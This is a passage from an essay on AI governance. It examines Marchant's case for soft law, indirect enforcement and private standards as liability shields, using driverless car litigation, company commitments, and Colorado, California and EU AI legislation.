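The team were surprised by how much of this came from governments. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant put the public sector's share at 36 per cent, the largest of any group. Governments acting alone produced about half of the European programmes, and private companies acting alone barely 1 per cent. In the United States, each produced slightly under a quarter. Marchant used these figures against critics who equate soft law with industry regulating itself. They do answer that criticism, but nearly four-fifths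 of the database consists of principles, recommendations and strategies, and a government's AI strategy may require very little of any particular company.

Only 31 per cent of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for implementation or enforcement. This figure could be too low, since some organisations may have had mechanisms they didn't publicise. It could also make enforcement look stronger than it was, because the team counted staff training and internal committees as well as outside verification, and did not test whether any of them worked. Marchant concluded that soft law was in "crisis", with too many principles and too little implementation.

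### Indirect enforcement

He hoped to fix this with indirect enforcement, in which insurers, journals, customers, courts and others can penalise those who ignore soft law. His favourite example is stem cell research, where the leading journals require scientists to show that they followed agreed research standards. The standards are voluntary, but scientists who ignore them cannot publish in the journals that matter most to their careers.

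Marchant suggested that AI journals could do the same. That might influence university researchers, but an AI company can sell a product without publishing a paper about it, so the journals have much less power over the companies he worried about most.

Insurers have more leverage. After paying out heavily over asbestos, liability insurers became wary of products with unknown and potentially unlimited risks. Wallach and Marchant wrote that insurers increasingly required nanotechnology companies to adopt a risk-management programme as a condition of cover, which often meant promising to follow a voluntary standard or code. An insurer can impose such a condition without waiting for an official definition of a nanomaterial. However, insurance does not appear among the 634 AI programmes.

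In court, somebody injured by a product may have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. A recognised private standard can help define reasonable care, and breaking it can count as evidence against the company. Following the standard can help the company's defence, which is the basis of Marchant's later interest in liability shields. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company for deceiving its customers if it publicly promises to follow a code and then doesn't. Large buyers can also refuse to deal with suppliers that lack a certificate, as many already do with the ISO 9001 standard for quality management.

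Several of these pressures depend on hard law. The Commission relies on its statute, and insurers care about liability because courts can order their clients to pay. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of car insurers, who fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. They want accurate ratings because they pay the claims, but nearly every US state requires car owners to buy the insurance. The article also casts doubt on whether customers can take the insurers' place in AI, because a rogue model might attack a company that was neither its developer nor its user.

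### Soft Law 2.0

Gutierrez and Marchant called soft law with such pressures built in "Soft Law 2.0". Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) presented it in *Soft Law 2.0* as an "agile and effective governance approach" for AI. The project's earlier *Soft law 2.0* post had called for designers to build a reason to comply and a means of showing compliance into every programme from the start.

*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) drew on the project's historical studies to look for incentives that might work in AI. As Gutierrez later summarised the findings, organisations follow soft law because they expect hard law, want to prevent it, or benefit from compliance in some other way. American video game publishers, for instance, created their own age-rating system to avoid one imposed by Congress. The other benefits include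 a better reputation, insurance cover, grants and protection in lawsuits.

The post lists measures an organisation can take itself, such as training staff, writing procedures, setting aside a budget and measuring results. The organisation can also bring in outsiders to verify its claims, or use its position as a customer to make suppliers comply. A committee, a dedicated unit or a senior executive has to be responsible for these measures. The team admitted they did not yet know which combination worked best.

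Fear of legislation is a doubtful incentive. It worked on the games publishers because they believed Congress might act. If the pacing problem is as bad as Marchant thinks, AI companies have less reason to expect legislation, so the incentive is weakest where soft law is most needed.

Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that new outside firms certifying AI systems have an incentive to approve too readily because they have no established reputation to lose. Financial auditors, at least in theory, risk a valuable reputation when they approve bad accounts. Marchant wanted campaign groups and other independent bodies to have an equal say in writing standards, but that would not stop a certifier from pleasing the company that pays it.

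### Promises, profits and democratic consent

Marchant accepted in 2019 that the "good guys" would follow soft law while the "bad guys" ignored it, and that companies sometimes used it to look responsible. In 2021 he wrote for the Carnegie Council that guidelines work best when companies gain from following them, for instance because their products then work with everyone else's. But AI, he wrote, requires some guidelines that "will hurt their profits", such as those against deploying ways to manipulate people. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that an organisation will "certainly" abandon a programme if enforcing it is not in the organisation's interest.

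Later evidence mostly supports their doubts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Jennifer Wang and colleagues in 2025, scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model. The scores counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe, but the public still cannot rely on a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

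Companies can also withdraw a promise. Marchant's 2019 paper listed Google's AI principles of June 2018 among its examples of company soft law. The principles included a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed that pledge in February 2025. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that breaks a public commitment, but a deception case is much harder to make when the company openly changes the commitment first.

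Hard law does not guarantee disclosure either. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not file a report under the European Union's AI Act about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package repository. LawAI suggests this may be partly because it is unclear what the Act requires. Vague wording, which Marchant considered a common defect of soft law, can weaken statutes too.

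Soft law would face a democratic objection even if every company complied. How much risk to public health or jobs to accept in return for a more efficient service is a political choice, and citizens cannot vote out a standards committee. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, favoured cooperation among governments, companies and civil society, but warned that standard-setting may lack transparency and democratic legitimacy. Some standards bodies charge for participation, which excludes groups that cannot pay.

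Marchant's best answer came from an IEEE working group he chaired on how organisations should govern their use of AI. Non-members could take part, and the pandemic had moved the meetings online, so philosophy students could join experts from large companies. This broadened the discussion but did not make the group accountable to the people its standard would affect, most of whom have probably never heard of it.

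Wallach asked Marchant whether companies could use soft law, or the illusion of it, to block effective regulation. "Absolutely", Marchant replied, though he also argued that soft law can prepare the way for binding rules by showing what works. His example in 2019 was a California resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that AI researchers and others had agreed two years earlier. A resolution of support is a very small step towards regulation. Europe is a better example, because the European Commission chose guidelines over new regulation in 2018 and then proposed binding rules in 2021. Soft law did not prevent hard law there, although the Commission might have acted sooner without it.

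## Private standards with legal force, and the test of recent AI laws

In July 2024, Marchant said in ASU News' *Exploring the intersection of law and technology* that Congress was "institutionally incapable" of providing an effective legal framework for AI. He did not want it to try either, because "any statutes would be obsolete by the time the ink dries". He said courts would have to decide the legal issues, which would take several years and leave everyone with uncertainty in the meantime.

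In the same interview, he called the choice between hard and soft law somewhat artificial, because every technology ends up with some of each. He thought the key question was how the two work together, and he was studying driverless cars to answer it.

### Standards as swords and shields

Marchant's *Swords and Shields* (2025) starts from a gap in US vehicle regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for cars but has set none for automated driving, and in 2020 it suggested that doing so might be premature. Marchant blamed the pacing problem, but also a legal requirement that would hinder even a faster agency, which is that federal vehicle standards must rest on objective, repeatable tests. The main danger with a driverless car is an unusual situation missing from its training data, and a manufacturer could easily design a car to pass any test announced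 in advance.

Private bodies have meanwhile written several standards. UL 4600, published in 2020 and revised less than two years later, requires a written "safety case" containing a list of the hazards, an argument that the vehicle avoids them, and test results as evidence. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when every component is working properly. An IEEE standard sets minimum assumptions about how other road users may behave. Marchant counted five major standards, one of them still in development, and thought they complemented one another.

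Manufacturers' experts helped write these standards, but no manufacturer had publicly committed to following any of them. Unlike compatibility standards, these standards mostly bring costs and legal responsibility, so Marchant looked to the courts to enforce them indirectly.

Someone hurt in a crash can sue the manufacturer for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or for a defective design. In many states the design claim depends on whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented or lessened the injury. Both claims therefore require jurors to decide what was reasonable, and jurors have little idea what is reasonable in driving software. Most US courts let them consider private standards, so the injured person can use a breach as evidence and the company can use compliance, though neither is conclusive. In a 2011 New Jersey case, for example, a federal court held that a staircase's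 departure from a voluntary standard was enough evidence of a defect for the injured plaintiff's case to go to a jury. Pennsylvania is the exception, since its courts do not let a manufacturer use compliance as a defence to a design claim.

Following a private standard protects a company most against punitive damages, which a jury awards on top of compensation to punish reckless conduct. Marchant thought makers of driverless cars were especially exposed to these damages, because jurors tend to fear unfamiliar technologies and are harsh on a product that was sold as safer and then hurt someone.

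Hurwitz and Lu's survey of reported decisions on technology injuries supports the word "partial". They found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and that breach is rarely enough by itself. This also limits the incentive to comply, because a company can't be sure in advance how much compliance will help it in court.

### A crash with and without compliance

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a junction where a parked van blocks its view, and hits a cyclist. Nothing on the taxi has broken. The cyclist has lost $500,000 in medical costs and earnings, and also seeks punitive damages.

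If the manufacturer followed UL 4600 and ISO 21448, it can show the jury a safety case that lists blocked views as a hazard, explains how the software responds and includes the test results. The plaintiff could still win, for example, if her expert shows that creeping forward at walking pace would have prevented the crash at almost no cost. The manufacturer would then owe her the $500,000, but she would struggle to prove that it had been reckless.

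If the manufacturer ignored both standards while its competitors followed them, her lawyer will argue that it skimped on safety to save money. The manufacturer might still win by proving that its own method was at least as safe, or that no car could have stopped in time. If it loses, it owes the $500,000 and has a much weaker defense against punitive damages.

Compliance would protect the first manufacturer less if its records showed repeated near misses at similar junctions and it had done nothing about them. Courts have allowed punitive damages against companies that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to fix it or warn people. Compliance with ISO 21448 would also matter less if a sensor had failed, because that standard covers normal operation. A judge can exclude a standard that does not address the risk in the case.

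### Why Marchant stopped short of immunity

Marchant had practical reasons for keeping the shield partial. Standards can go out of date, and industry experts usually dominate the committees that write them. A manufacturer might follow two of the five standards and claim credit for all of them. Nobody yet certified compliance with the driverless car standards, so a jury would have to judge it from long technical documents.

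His description of the standards provides a further reason. UL 4600 does not prescribe any particular engineering approach, and SAE, the engineering society developing the testing standard, planned to leave the threshold for acceptable performance to regulators and the market. Compliance is therefore good evidence that a company thought carefully about safety, but weaker evidence that the car was safe enough, which is what the jury has to decide.

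The legal scholar Ronen Avraham, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in February 2026, compared it with a more ambitious scheme he had proposed for medical malpractice. Under his scheme, private experts would write treatment guidelines within a statutory framework, and doctors who followed the guidelines would have complete immunity. The experts would be liable if their guidelines were inefficiently dangerous. They could not defend themselves by saying they had followed the best knowledge of the day, so they would have to keep updating their guidelines.

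Marchant left the incentives of existing standards bodies unchanged. Avraham thought this explained why Marchant stopped at partial protection. Carmakers are also large companies with influence over the standards, unlike individual doctors, and full immunity would leave them with too little reason to be careful. Avraham worried most about capture, in which manufacturers push for a weak standard and then ask the courts to reward them for meeting it. Marchant would let the injured person's lawyer argue that a standard favours industry, but this safeguard requires a lawyer who can afford experts to challenge a technical standard. Avraham suggested that standard-setters might eventually need outside evaluation, and perhaps liability of their own.

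### Liability shields for AI

Marchant and Jordan Buckwald then extended the idea from cars to AI in general, and from courts to legislatures. Their article *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology, argues that AI needs governing because it creates problems of safety, bias and privacy, among others. But the federal government is not regulating AI, and it threatens states that do with loss of funding and with preemption, meaning that federal law would override theirs. Different rules in every state could also impede innovation. Marchant and Buckwald therefore propose that states shield from liability AI systems that conform to "recognized comprehensive risk management standards".

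In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A shield is a shrewd response to this threat because it protects companies without imposing new duties, so they have little reason to fight it.

The obvious candidates for a "comprehensive" standard are the AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, and state legislators have already named both. The framework is voluntary but comes from a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO 42001 is a private international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both describe how to identify and manage risks, but neither sets limits such as a maximum error rate for a medical chatbot, so a company could follow either one faithfully and still release a system that hurts people.

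The protection could take many forms. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, compared the ways in which states already refer to outside standards:

| Law or bill | Role of outside standards |
|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Required of companies using high-risk AI; also a defence against the state attorney general |
| Texas's 2025 act | A defence for developers and users of AI |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must disclose whether and how they use them |
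| New York's RAISE Act | Developers must disclose how they handle them |
| Montana's SB 212 | Users must consider them when AI controls critical infrastructure |
| Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont | A safe harbour from product liability lawsuits |

The bills in the last row come closest to a full liability shield. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system to industry best practice and send the attorney general a data sheet on its training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A company that used the system but did not develop it would need only a risk management framework.

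Most of these bills do not say who decides whether a standard counts as recognised, though one in New York would leave that to the attorney general. Keeping the standards current is harder, because a statute that names one edition will go out of date like any other statute. One that automatically accepts every future edition stays current, but it lets a private committee change people's legal rights without a legislative vote, which some state courts may consider unconstitutional.

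States have some experience with this in cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* explains that Ohio has given companies that follow a listed security framework a defence to lawsuits over data breaches. When the publisher revises a framework, companies have a year to adopt the changes. By October 2025, six states protected companies with recognised security programmes from punitive damages, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025). This protection is closer to Marchant's partial shield for cars than to immunity.

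The most serious objection to a broad shield is that injured people would bear the losses. Under full immunity, the cyclist would recover nothing from the manufacturer that followed the standards, even if her expert proved that a cheap change would have prevented the crash. Capture also becomes more dangerous, because a jury can't give a weak standard little weight if a statute makes compliance decisive. And a shield is only valuable to companies that expect to lose lawsuits. Where the law on AI injuries is unclear, or victims can't prove what went wrong inside a model, companies may see little need for protection.

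*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo 2026) also defends private standards for AI and calls them a "second-best" approach, as Marchant did in 2019. Marchant's later proposal for a liability shield revises his earlier view in one respect, because the shield needs a statute, and in a 2024 interview he had said that any AI statute from Congress would be obsolete almost at once. He can fairly answer that a short state law which leaves the changing detail to standards bodies is a different kind of statute, since he had said in the same interview that policy should allow for changes in technology and be easy to modify. But he has to give up the sweeping claim about "any statutes".

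### Colorado's rewritten act

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states had adopted or enacted. The total includes minor measures as well as binding duties, but it is hard to reconcile with Marchant's 2021 claim that proposed AI statutes never pass. Some of the newer duties should also continue to make sense as AI models change. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Connecticut has required employers since October 2026 to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI.

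Colorado's law fared worse. In May 2024 the state passed a broad act against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The governor signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They postponed it to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and on 14 May the state repealed and replaced the act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The original act never took effect, so no court tested its defence for companies that followed NIST or ISO standards.

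Colorado's replacement act is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI lawsuit, even though the suit had challenged the earlier act. The state was still writing the detailed rules that month. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that final rules would appear only shortly before companies had to obey them. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for a gap of at least twelve months. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and that promise would not bind him later.

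The first act failed because of its breadth, which is a matter of design, and because of political resistance. AI improved enormously between 2024 and 2026, but that did not cause the failure, since unfair rejection by a hiring system was the same wrong at the end of the period as at the beginning. The legislature was not slow either. It passed, postponed and replaced the act within two years. The late rules are a better example of the pacing problem, although they are behind the state's own deadline rather than behind the technology.

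### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill on the most advanced AI models. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said that it applied stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they use national and international standards. They can revise the framework, but they must publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a safety promise quietly.

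SB 53 keeps up with technical change fairly well. Companies write the technical detail, and a state department must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Its weaknesses are mostly political. Legislators weakened the act by giving up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), and faster drafting would not have saved those provisions.

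California also came close to adopting a liability shield. According to The Dispatch, a 2025 draft of another bill, SB 813, would have protected AI developers from all tort claims over harmful use of their systems if they met standards set by a licensed private body. Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. Xinhua's report on the signing describes criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations but mentions no shield. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. A software trade group opposed both measures, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

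### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, basing its duties on how risky each use of AI was. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could be put to almost any use. The Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records. The Commission gained the power to enforce that chapter on 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. It can now evaluate these models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

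This is the best recent evidence for Marchant's thesis, because a new technology made a law's structure unworkable before legislators had passed it. But they fixed it in time, and part of the remaining delay was deliberate. The Act gave providers of new models a year to prepare, and a further year before the Commission could fine them.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but in June the Parliament and Council approved a postponement. The new dates are December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for the rest (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Companies wanted relief, politicians worried about Europe's competitiveness, and the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Legislators kept the duties on risk management,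 data and human oversight, so they had not concluded that technology had made those duties obsolete.

Those missing standards are awkward for Marchant, because the Act uses an arrangement much like the one he recommends. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Leaving the detail to standards bodies did not remove the delay in this case, because the legislature ended up waiting for those bodies.

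Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the Union had only gained time. She objected to the Act's content, which she believes demands too much of high-risk systems. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, had criticised the idea of a pause before it happened, in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (November 2025). He blamed the Act's design. The Act is presented as "future-proof", but it has no system for continuously monitoring its own effects, and the Commission controls a slow and often politicised revision process.

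Schrepel wanted the law to collect data on its results in machine-readable form and to set thresholds that would trigger revision, such as a certain number of reported incidents or a certain level of compliance costs for small companies. This improves on the periodic reviews that Marchant recommended in 2011, since evidence rather than a fixed date would trigger the process. But the two examples could easily lead to opposite changes, because incidents are a reason for stricter rules and compliance costs are a reason for looser ones, and politicians would still have to choose. The Union took about seven months to agree on the 2026 amendments, which mainly moved dates. The thresholds would also depend on companies reporting their incidents, which OpenAI did not do in the RubyGems case.
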